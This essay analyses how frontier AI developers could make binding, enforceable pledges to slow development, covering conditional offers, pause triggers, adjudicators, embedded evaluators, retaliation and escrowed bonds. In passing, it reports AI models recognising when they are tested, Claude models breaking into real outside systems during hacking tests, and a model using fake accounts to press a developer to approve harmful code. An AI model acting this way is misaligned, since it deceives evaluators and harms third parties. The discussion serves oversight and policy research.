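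The offers also set no deadline for firms to respond, and nobody collects the responses. No offer includes a penalty for breaking it, and the conditional offers don't specify how much a rival has to slow down before the duty begins.

These gaps matter even if everyone is sincere. Suppose an organiser treated the January and June offers as binding and tried to work out who must hold back. If one Chinese developer declined, Hassabis's condition would fail and Google DeepMind would drop out. Google DeepMind is near the frontier, so Anthropic's condition would also fail. Nobody would hold back, although two of the leading companies had said they were willing to.

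Amodei's December condition has the same weakness, but he has a reason to accept it. In the five-developer example, requiring all five to join rules out an agreement that four would find worthwhile. However, the payoffs in the table don't depend on which rival stays out. If the fifth developer is in an authoritarian state, and the other four think its victory would be a disaster in itself, they may be right to insist that it join.

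The companies could build a modest contract from measures they have already put forward. It could require Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps to build its successors, and the embedded evaluators could check compliance. The organiser would still have to set the number of signatories required, a closing date and a penalty. Starting small would also limit the damage if other firms didn't comply. If the measure is a tenth as strict as holding back fully, and its losses and gains shrink in proportion, a firm that is the only one to keep it loses 0.15 instead of 1.5. The firm would still be tempted to cheat, because cheating would gain it the same 0.15.

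### Why one promise spread so quickly

OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators in two and a half hours, without any negotiation. If Amodei had made the promise conditional on OpenAI doing the same, Altman would have had a reason to bargain over the terms or wait for Google. Because the promise was unconditional, Altman only had to decide whether OpenAI would match it.

Admitting evaluators costs a firm much less than holding back a model, so the evaluator case does not show that going first works better than making conditional offers. Suppose a safety measure gave every firm a benefit of 1, as holding back does in the example, but cost the firm adopting it 0.6 instead of 2.5. Each firm would then gain 0.4 by adopting it, whatever its rivals did. Such a measure can spread quickly because no firm needs assurance that the others will adopt it too.

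Reputation can make it even easier for a developer to follow another's lead. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few recruits have done this, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Once Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators, a rival that refused to do the same would have looked as if it had something to hide.

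OpenAI may also have been ready to move anyway. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside the company in recent weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). ABC News reported that he also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. Nor does OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic show that it has done so. By late November, Amodei had reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, while Altman's first announcement said only that there would be more to share soon.

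The training delay is a better test of whether restraint that requires sacrifice spreads in the same way. Anthropic again acted first, set no conditions, and invited others to follow. An AsiaOne report eight days later mentioned no company that had done so. This is weak evidence, because a week is a short time to decide to change a training schedule, but the contrast with September is what the example would lead us to expect.

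There is still a good reason to begin with evaluator access, the less demanding measure. Amodei calls it the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable. If a company with outside evaluators in its offices offers to slow down on the condition that its rivals do too, the rivals have some way of finding out whether it has slowed down. If the companies made the conditional promises first, each would have to take the others' word.

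### Publicity and advantage

Critics suspected from the first day that the September plan served Anthropic's interests. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei means what he says, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise any part that gets in its way.

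Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. A leader has more to gain than a laggard from an agreement that keeps everybody in their current positions. Amodei was also not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, which raised $81 billion less than ten weeks after the essay. The companies had a political motive too, since congressional elections were 51 days away and legislators were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Musk's support came from a rival, but Anthropic is also a major customer for his data centres.

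Some of the companies' behaviour is hard to explain as publicity for a share sale. OpenAI postponed its own sale, and in an interview released the same day as the essay, Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would not go public in 2026. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, too late to attract buyers to the offering.

The delay was also a competitive sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead gives up almost half its lead by waiting that long.

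The motive for the unconditional steps hardly matters, since a delay slows training regardless. The conditional offers are more open to suspicion, because even a firm that intends to cheat gives up nothing by making one. It gets good publicity if its rivals refuse, and it can still release its system if they agree. Amodei's offer depends on China's participation, which he thinks is unlikely, so it gives other companies very little evidence of what Anthropic would do if China took part.

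On the night the essay appeared, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier without waiting for the government. He wrote that otherwise their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour. This is too demanding a test of sincerity, since a company that truly wants everyone to slow down may still lose by doing so alone.

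A fairer test would be to offer the companies an actual assurance contract. A firm that meant its offer would risk very little by signing, and one that refused would have to explain why. Charlie Bullock, another critic, applied a similar standard to legislation, pointing out that Anthropic had backed only one federal bill, which contained none of the proposals in Amodei's essay. He asked the company to take public positions on such bills. 林 reports that Amodei responded with five kinds of rule that Anthropic would support, including mandatory testing and a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement. It was still unclear whether the company would endorse a particular bill.

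### A walkout by researchers

Employees could also make a conditional pledge without waiting for their employers. Under a proposal published in May 2026, researchers at each frontier lab would promise to stop work on making models more capable for a set number of months, but only once a set number of their peers at every lab had made the same promise. This is an assurance contract with an activation threshold and a fixed duration, both of which the companies' offers lack.

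The plan would begin with a survey asking researchers when they would be willing to stop, which would help set the thresholds. A website would then collect pledges and publish a running count for each lab, with letters in place of the labs' names. Signatories could see when the threshold was near and make plans, but managers could not easily tell how many of their own staff had signed. Once the threshold was reached, signatories could take unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

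Researchers' incentives differ from their companies'. A researcher who stops work risks their job and reputation, but doesn't bear the firm's loss of 2.5 in business. The risk to each researcher shrinks as more colleagues join, because a lab can dismiss five people more easily than five hundred. Many researchers may therefore be in a stag hunt even if their employers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

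The personal risks are still serious. US labour law protects employees who jointly stop work over their pay or conditions, but its protection is less certain for those who object to what their company makes. Many researchers at American labs are foreigners, and those on the common H-1B work visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. Researchers in China could face government scrutiny as well as dismissal.

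Counting people anonymously is also difficult. The organiser has to confirm that each signatory works at a lab, and the obvious way is to email their work address, which their employer can read. The proposal gives no risk-free method. People who change jobs would also need a way to withdraw their pledges, so the count could fall just as it neared the threshold.

The seven suggested labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an 80% chance of reaching its threshold, independently of the others, the chance that all seven did so would be only 21%. Leaving out the two Chinese labs would raise this to 33%, but some American researchers might then refuse to sign. One reader of the proposal estimated that the slower American labs were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long walkout without them would mostly change which labs were ahead.

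The author could not run the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it on. Nobody is known to have done so. More than a thousand employees signed the July petition, as did several of their bosses, but it was a general statement that didn't require them to give up anything. A walkout is also becoming less effective, because it would slow the labs only while they depend on their researchers, and AI systems are taking over more of that work.

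## Who decides that the condition is met

The researchers' walkout would start when a website had counted enough pledges, and anyone could check the count. Most of the companies' offers have conditions that are harder to judge. Somebody has to decide when the duty to hold back starts, whether each developer is complying, and when the duty ends.

The Anthropic Institute wrote in its June essay that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". As Felstead notes, Anthropic acknowledged that no existing institution has both the authority and the technical ability to decide that a model is too dangerous to build.

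### What can start the duty

A trigger should be easy to check and hard to dodge. The main kinds differ on both counts.

| Trigger | How precise it is | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of signatures | Exact | Recruit signatories that have nothing to hold back |
| Date | Exact | Finish the dangerous work first |
| Evaluation result | Exact score, uncertain meaning | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to pass |
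| Incident | Depends on the definition | Avoid looking, or call the incident minor |
| Rate of progress | Depends on the measure and the starting period | Choose a flattering measure, or keep results secret |

A count of signatures and a date are the most precise conditions, but neither depends on how dangerous the models are. A pause due to begin on 1 March would also give every developer a reason to finish its riskiest training run before then.

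An evaluation result has more to do with danger, but tests become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's guide to the report, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that its models scored too high for the tests to show further improvement. Tests can also be inconclusive. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in June 2026 METR tried and failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work by itself on software tasks. An agreement therefore has to specify how to treat an inconclusive test, because counting it as a pass would benefit a developer whose model is hard to test.

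The timing of a test matters too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that models can recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence.

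An incident, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, is stronger evidence of danger, but somebody has to find it. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had got into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which that search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts drawn from a wider range and found nothing else as serious.

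A pledge triggered by the January incident would have started about seven months late, and a company less willing to investigate might never have started it. The parties could also have argued over whether the case counted, because the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

A rate of progress is the condition closest to what worries Amodei, and the hardest to define. METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, told a parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed. Anthropic's safety policy also uses a doubling to define "highly capable" models, but it measures against the pace of 2018 to 2024, so the same acceleration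 could meet one standard and miss the other. A pledge that starts when the rate of progress doubles has to specify the tasks and the baseline period in advance.

### A scheme in which one failed test stops everybody

Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett the most developed proposal for a pause. It uses evaluation results as its trigger and has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
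2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Developers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

The third step would oblige OpenAI to stop if another company had a dangerous model, whereas OpenAI's clause about rivals allows it to relax its safeguards in that case.

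The word "similar" is the weak point, because every developer can find some difference between its own model and the one that failed. If three of the five developers in the example decide that their models are different enough, the two that pause lose 0.5 each.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who can make a developer pause. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and the only pressure to do so comes from the public. This is easy to set up, but it does not resolve the prisoner's dilemma. In the second version, the developers sign a formal agreement. Each knows what the others have agreed to do, but they can still dispute whether a model failed, and this version carries the greatest risk under competition law.

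In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This keeps developers from going easy on their own models, but a single mistake by the auditor stops the whole industry. The fourth version makes testing and pausing a legal duty, so no developer has to trust the others' promises. Felstead thinks legislation would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term, and a national law would not bind developers abroad.

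The closest thing to a shared auditor so far is a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the four companies would act against their developers. The pilot showed that competitors will give the same outsider access, but none of the companies had agreed to stop if METR found a problem.

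### False alarms and missed dangers

Suppose evaluators run 20 tests a year on harmless models and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that all 20 give the right answer is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. If any failed test pauses everyone, the chance of at least one needless pause in a year is about 64%.

A second test can confirm the first before everyone stops. If the two tests' errors are independent, both give a false alarm for only one harmless model in 400, and the chance of a needless pause in a year drops to about 5%. But a dangerous model can then avoid triggering a pause by passing either test. If each test catches 90% of dangerous models, a single test misses 10% of them, and a rule that requires a model to fail both misses 19%.

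| Rule for pausing everyone | Chance of a needless pause in a year | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| One test, which the model fails | 64% | 10% |
| Two tests, and the model fails both | 5% | 19% |
| Three tests, and the model fails at least two | 14% | 3% |

Requiring two failures out of three tests produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer dangerous models than a single test. It isn't much more work than running two tests, because evaluators need the third only when the first two disagree, which happens for about one harmless model in ten.

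A second failed test also makes an alarm more believable. If one in twenty tested models is dangerous, the chance that a given model is dangerous is about 49% after one failed test and about 94% after two. Executives are more likely to accept an expensive pause after the second failure.

All these figures assume that the tests' errors are independent, but real tests often share flaws. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the chance of a needless pause would be about 40% rather than 5%. Shared blind spots are worse, because a model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them will pass any number of them. Using evaluators with different methods helps more than repeating the same test.

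The developer whose model failed could pause at once, while the others carry on until the second test's result is known. A false alarm would then usually delay one company by a week or two. If all five instead paused for a month, each would lose about 0.2 and gain nothing, since there was no danger to reduce.

The one-failure rule also creates odd incentives. A developer in the lead has reason to avoid testing thoroughly, because finding a danger stops its own work, while a developer that is behind may be happy to fail, because its failure stops the leader too. Both incentives are reasons to have someone other than the developers choose and run the tests.

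### Checking compliance and ending the pause

To check that a company isn't training a model, the adjudicator needs access to its computing records and staff. Monitoring chips and electricity use might also reveal a very large hidden training run, but it reveals much less about smaller experiments.

A company can be sincere and still be wrong about its own compliance. The ai.rud.is guide reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the automated filters that guard against chemical and biological misuse. If a pledge had required that filter, Anthropic would have been in breach during the gap while saying in good faith that it was complying. An adjudicator that relied on the company's statements would have made the same mistake.

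The easiest way to end a pause is to set a date. A date reassures the companies, but it may arrive before anyone has dealt with the danger. A safety threshold, as in Alaga and Schuett's fifth step, avoids that problem, but the pause could last indefinitely if no developer can meet the threshold. A compromise is a pause that expires after, say, three months unless the adjudicator finds that the danger remains.

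The parties also have to decide whether everyone resumes together or each developer resumes when its own system is safe. Resuming separately rewards good safety work. In the example, a developer that makes its system safe and releases it while the others hold back gets 5, because it keeps its business and adds no danger. The other four still get 2.5 each. But if the fix doesn't work, the developer that releases gets 4 and the others get 1.5 each. Since the developer gets more than 2.5 by releasing in either case, its claim that the fix works is very weak evidence that it does.

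### Who could be the adjudicator

Government institutes have public money and no product to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but its judgements can be as open to dispute as anyone else's. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one of the institute's tests, in which an Anthropic model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that this was the most aggressive model in the tests, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because Anthropic had trained them better or because they recognised the test. Of these explanations, only better training would be a reason to lift a pause.

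A national institute would also struggle to judge a global pause, because Chinese developers would probably not accept a ruling from London or Washington, nor American developers one from Beijing.

The other candidates are private organisations, including METR and the evaluators to whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access in September 2026. ABC News reported that Amodei's plan gave these evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic said in October that METR's access had begun. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements differ considerably.

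| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings | Two public reports | One public report, with nothing on internal-only models |
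| Company's control | May require some redactions | May request redactions of confidential information | Approves staff and access; may request redactions |

METR's access at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still insist on removing certain sensitive findings.

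OpenAI has delivered less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he thinks the evaluators are well chosen and the pilot plausibly satisfies the weaker White House pledge. Transluce expects a fuller assessment early in 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

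Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models a conditional pledge about training would cover. If Transluce found that such a model was dangerous, it could tell OpenAI's executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the rivals whose duty to pause depended on the finding.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and a rival would at least learn that Apollo could not verify something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal.

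### How far an outsider can judge today

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence of what an adjudicator could do. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

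A best guess of this kind is of limited use to an adjudicator, because its effect depends on what the pledge requires an outsider to show. Given the same finding, Anthropic could have continued under a pledge that lets a developer proceed until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous, but would have had to stop under one that requires a developer to stop until an outsider can confidently rule out the danger.

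Jurkovic and colleagues had less access than METR's embedded team has now. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block their review or cut parts of it, though it did neither. Even so, the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. A rival with only the public version would have been too optimistic about that monitoring.

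Sixteen days later METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had supplied extensive private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. If crossing that threshold had triggered a pause, the developer and the adjudicator could have disagreed about whether the pause had begun.

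METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

Showing other people the evidence is harder. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions had affected them. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full version, White refused and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

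Rivals most need to trust the adjudicator's findings, but Anthropic most wants to keep the evidence from them. An adjudicator can partly solve this problem by answering a narrow question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. In a pause, the claim might be that the company has run no training job above a certain size since it signed. The evaluator could publish its answer without revealing the company's methods.

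### Who appoints the adjudicator, and who pays

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can shop for a favorable result. Suppose three evaluators would each wrongly pass a dangerous model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A developer that asks all three and publishes only the best result then has a 27% chance of getting a pass. Anthropic has proposed requiring developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent such shopping.

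Payment can distort judgement even if nobody intends it to. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer and take no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for each company to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire is a more awkward case because OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion, according to a report cited by Mowshowitz.

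Unpaid evaluators may still have ties to the companies. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models. Sceptics had a similar concern about METR, and thought its financial and personal links to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to competitors. Such links don't show that METR's judgements are biased, and its reviews have criticised Anthropic, but Anthropic's rivals would also need to trust METR because its finding could stop their work. OpenAI, at least, has hired METR as well, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on cooling-off periods and disclosing conflicts of interest.

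Developers that signed a joint pledge could pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, committing the money for several years so that no company could punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing its share. They could make appointments as in commercial arbitration, where each side commonly names one member of a panel and those members choose the chair. They would have to make the appointments before any model failed a test, because after a failure each developer would know which evaluator it wanted.

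## What keeps a signatory to its word

An adjudicator can find that a developer has broken its pledge, but the finding matters only if the developer then loses something. In the five-developer example, each firm gets 2.5 under a full agreement, but a firm that releases its system while the other four hold back gets 4. The extra 1.5 gives every signatory a reason to break its pledge from the day the contract takes effect. Rivals can respond to a breach by releasing their own systems, a third party can keep money the offender deposited in advance, and courts and regulators can impose penalties.

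### Retaliation

Suppose the agreement runs for many periods and the first breach ends it for good. A firm that keeps its word gets 2.5 in every period. A firm that breaks it gets 4 once and 0 ever after, because all five then release. Let *w* be the weight that a firm gives to the next period's payoff compared with this period's. A payoff two periods away counts for *w*², and so on, so keeping the agreement is worth

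2.5 + 2.5*w* + 2.5*w*² + ... = 2.5 / (1 − *w*)

Breaking the pledge is worth 4 to the firm. The firm complies when *w* is 0.375 or more, because 1 − *w* is then no more than 2.5/4, or 0.625, and keeping the pledge is at least as good as breaking it.

An ordinary business easily meets this condition. A company that discounts the future by 10% a year still values money next month at more than 99% of the same amount today. But in a race, *w* also depends on the chance that the agreement will still matter next month. If each month brings a one-in-ten chance that somebody wins outright or that new technology makes the agreement obsolete, *w* drops to about 0.9.

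Slow detection makes the condition harder to meet. If rivals need *m* periods to discover a breach and respond, the firm that broke the agreement collects 4 in each of those periods. Breaking the agreement is then worth 4(1 − *w*ᵐ)/(1 − *w*), so the firm complies only if *w*ᵐ is at least 0.375.

| Periods before rivals respond | Smallest *w* at which a firm complies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
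| 3 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.92 |

If a period is a month and *w* is 0.9, retaliation deters a breach as long as rivals respond within nine months. If *w* is 0.8, they have only four months. Rivals notice a product launch the same day, but a secret training run might stay hidden for longer than that.

Even immediate detection doesn't deter a developer if breaking the agreement is likely enough to give it a lead so large that its rivals can no longer hurt it. Suppose such a lead is worth 10 in every later period. With *w* at 0.9, complying is worth 25. Breaking the agreement is worth 4 plus 90 times the chance of getting the lead, so breaking it is the better choice once that chance exceeds 23%. This may be close to how some developers see their position. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic claimed in the filing for its share sale that it would lose to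 its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. A company that believes this has little reason to fear retaliation that comes after it has succeeded.

A fixed end date also gives firms a reason to break a pause. Nobody can retaliate after the last month, so every firm releases in that month. Since they will all release then anyway, the threat of retaliation can't deter a release in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. The parties can avoid this by leaving the end date uncertain. If firms otherwise value next month as much as this one, a 37.5% chance of renewal each month is enough to keep them in the pause.

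The threat to end the agreement for good may also be hard to believe. After one breach, the other four still get 1.5 each if they keep to the agreement and 0 if they all release, so the offender may expect them to keep to it. A shorter punishment is easier to believe. If the four release for one period and then everyone returns to the agreement, the offender gains 1.5 now and loses 2.5 in the next period. That deters any firm whose *w* is at least 0.6, and it does less damage if the accusation is false. But the firms can return to restraint only if they can withdraw what they released, which is impossible for a model that anyone can download and keep.

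### A deposit large enough to matter

An escrowed bond works even if the firm cares nothing about the future, because the firm has already handed over the money. An offender gains 1.5 if the other four stay in the agreement, and loses the bond if the adjudicator catches it. The bond multiplied by the chance of detection must therefore be at least 1.5.

The same rule gives a rough figure in dollars. Suppose a company's revenue is $10 billion a quarter, and an early release would raise it by 20% for two quarters. The company would gain $4 billion. If the chance of detection is 50%, the bond has to be $8 billion.

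| Chance of detection | Bond in the example | Bond for the $10 billion-a-quarter company |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | $4 billion |
| 75% | 2 | $5.3 billion |
| 50% | 3 | $8 billion |
| 25% | 6 | $16 billion |
| 10% | 15 | $40 billion |

This calculation is only an illustration. Profit would be a better measure than revenue and would lead to a smaller bond, while customers who stay for years would justify a larger one. Mistakes by the adjudicator also increase the bond required. If the adjudicator catches half of all offenders but also takes the bond from one honest firm in ten, breaking the pledge raises a firm's risk of losing the bond by only 40 percentage points, and the bond has to be 3.75 instead of 3.

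The largest developers could afford an $8 billion bond. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A firm that keeps its word gets its bond back, so it loses only the extra return the money could have earned elsewhere. If that return is 10 percentage points a year above what the escrow account pays, an $8 billion bond costs $800 million a year. A smaller developer could not put up the same sum, but it has less revenue to gain by breaking its word, so the contract could set each bond at 80% of the firm's quarterly revenue.

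A bond can add to the deterrent effect of retaliation. A firm with a *w* of only 0.3 values compliance at about 3.6 and a breach at 4, so retaliation alone would not restrain it. The firm would comply if it were also certain to lose a bond of 0.43 for breaching.

### How a deposit scheme would run

Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, designed a deposit scheme for agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol, where no authority can fine the parties. It has two stages:

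1. Each party decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution.
2. If everybody has paid, those who then do their share get their deposits back, and those who don't lose them. If anybody has failed to pay, the institution refunds every deposit and nobody has any duty.

The deposit has to exceed a party's cost of contributing minus the benefit it gets from its own contribution. For a developer, that is 2.5 minus 1, or 1.5. Once all five have paid their deposits, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because restraint is each developer's best choice whatever the others do. In the published version, *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (2009), players get their deposits back as soon as they contribute.

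The scheme is itself an assurance contract that takes effect only if everyone joins, so universal refusal is also an equilibrium. That equilibrium becomes more stable if the institution keeps a small part of each deposit to cover its expenses, but a refund bonus larger than the amount kept would eliminate the equilibrium.

Gerber and Wichardt point out that an institution holding deposits only has to refuse to return them, which is much easier than collecting a fine from a government afterwards. They also suggest that depositors should have to prove that they did their share. For AI developers, this would shift some of the difficulty of detecting violations onto the suspected firm. An honest company could easily prove that it hasn't released a model, but it may struggle to prove that it didn't run a secret training job, and it could lose billions for failing to do so.

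A party must also be able to afford the deposit and the contribution at the same time. Gerber and Wichardt propose proceeding in steps and returning the deposits after each one. If monthly checks and quick responses limited the head start to one month, the company in the dollar example would gain about $0.7 billion by cheating, and a $1.3 billion bond would be enough to deter it at even odds.

### Slowing an offender down

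The penalty for breaking a safety commitment can be a loss of speed instead of money, as in a series of models by Han and colleagues. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two developers share a market in proportion to how fast they work. Suppose the market is worth 4 in each round, precautions cost a developer 1, and skipping them makes it 50% faster. Two careful developers net 1 each. A careless developer with a careful rival takes 60% of the market and nets 2.4, while the rival nets 0.6.

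*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race between two developers, who can commit to safety before it starts. The commitment stands only if both agree. A developer that then acts unsafely may face a sanction that slows it down, either from its rival, which also loses some speed by punishing, or from an outside institution such as the European Union. Developers that never committed face no sanction. Sanctioning every fast developer could suppress speed that does no harm, which is the over-regulation in the title. A later survey of this work, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), concludes that such commitments produce high levels of whatever behaviour is best for the whole group.

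The result supports binding pledges, but only if the sanction is severe. With the payoffs above, a careless developer remains better off than a careful one until the sanction cuts its speed to a third of its rival's. A government that controlled the supply of AI chips could slow a developer that much, but a rival company probably could not. The models also describe a population whose members interact repeatedly. Five companies in a single race would have fewer chances to learn that cheating leaves them worse off.

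### Who holds the money and who gets it

The bond's holder should be an institution, such as a bank or an arbitration body, that gains nothing from either outcome. It must also have no power to waive the forfeit. In Schelling's example of a house buyer's bet, the seller could pay the third party to call off the bet, and an offender could similarly try to buy its bond back at a discount. If Chinese and American developers both sign, the bonds should be held in a country that neither government can easily pressure. A bond would then bind a foreign developer that no American court could reach.

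The obvious recipients of a forfeited bond are the other signatories. If they share a bond of 3, each gets 0.75, which raises its payoff after the breach from 1.5 to 2.25. That is still below the 2.5 it would have had under a full agreement, so nobody gains from a rival's breach unless the bond is above 4. A false accusation is profitable whatever the size of the bond, since a signatory that gets an honest rival condemned keeps its 2.5 and adds its share of the bond. Sending the money to a charity or a public research fund would remove both gains, but it would leave the injured firms without compensation and make the bond harder to defend in court.

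Some designers would replace the holder with a smart contract, a computer program on a shared digital ledger that pays out automatically when certain conditions are met. This removes the risk that a holder steals the money or gives in to pressure. But the program can't inspect a data centre, so somebody has to report when a developer has trained a forbidden model. If that report is wrong, the program still pays out. The parties would therefore still need an adjudicator they all trusted, and would have to decide in advance whether anyone could reverse a mistaken payment.

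Most existing proposals for AI bonds are designed for purposes other than enforcing pledges. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors put up money and earn interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. They would demand more interest from a careless developer, which would give it a reason to improve its safety standards. However, the money belongs to investors and is paid out only after a disaster, so a developer that broke a pledge without causing one would forfeit nothing.

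Oxford Law Blogs (2025) described a scheme that would give developers more reason to watch one another. If one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them was. In the example, a rival's release would then expose the other four to liability as well as disaster, so they would be more willing to report and punish the release. A government would have to impose the scheme, since few companies would volunteer to insure their competitors.

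### Whether a court would enforce the bond

A published safety policy is usually not a contract, because nobody has promised the company anything in return. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without asking anyone. If developers exchange pledges in a signed agreement, and competition law allows the agreement, each can take the others to court for breaking it.

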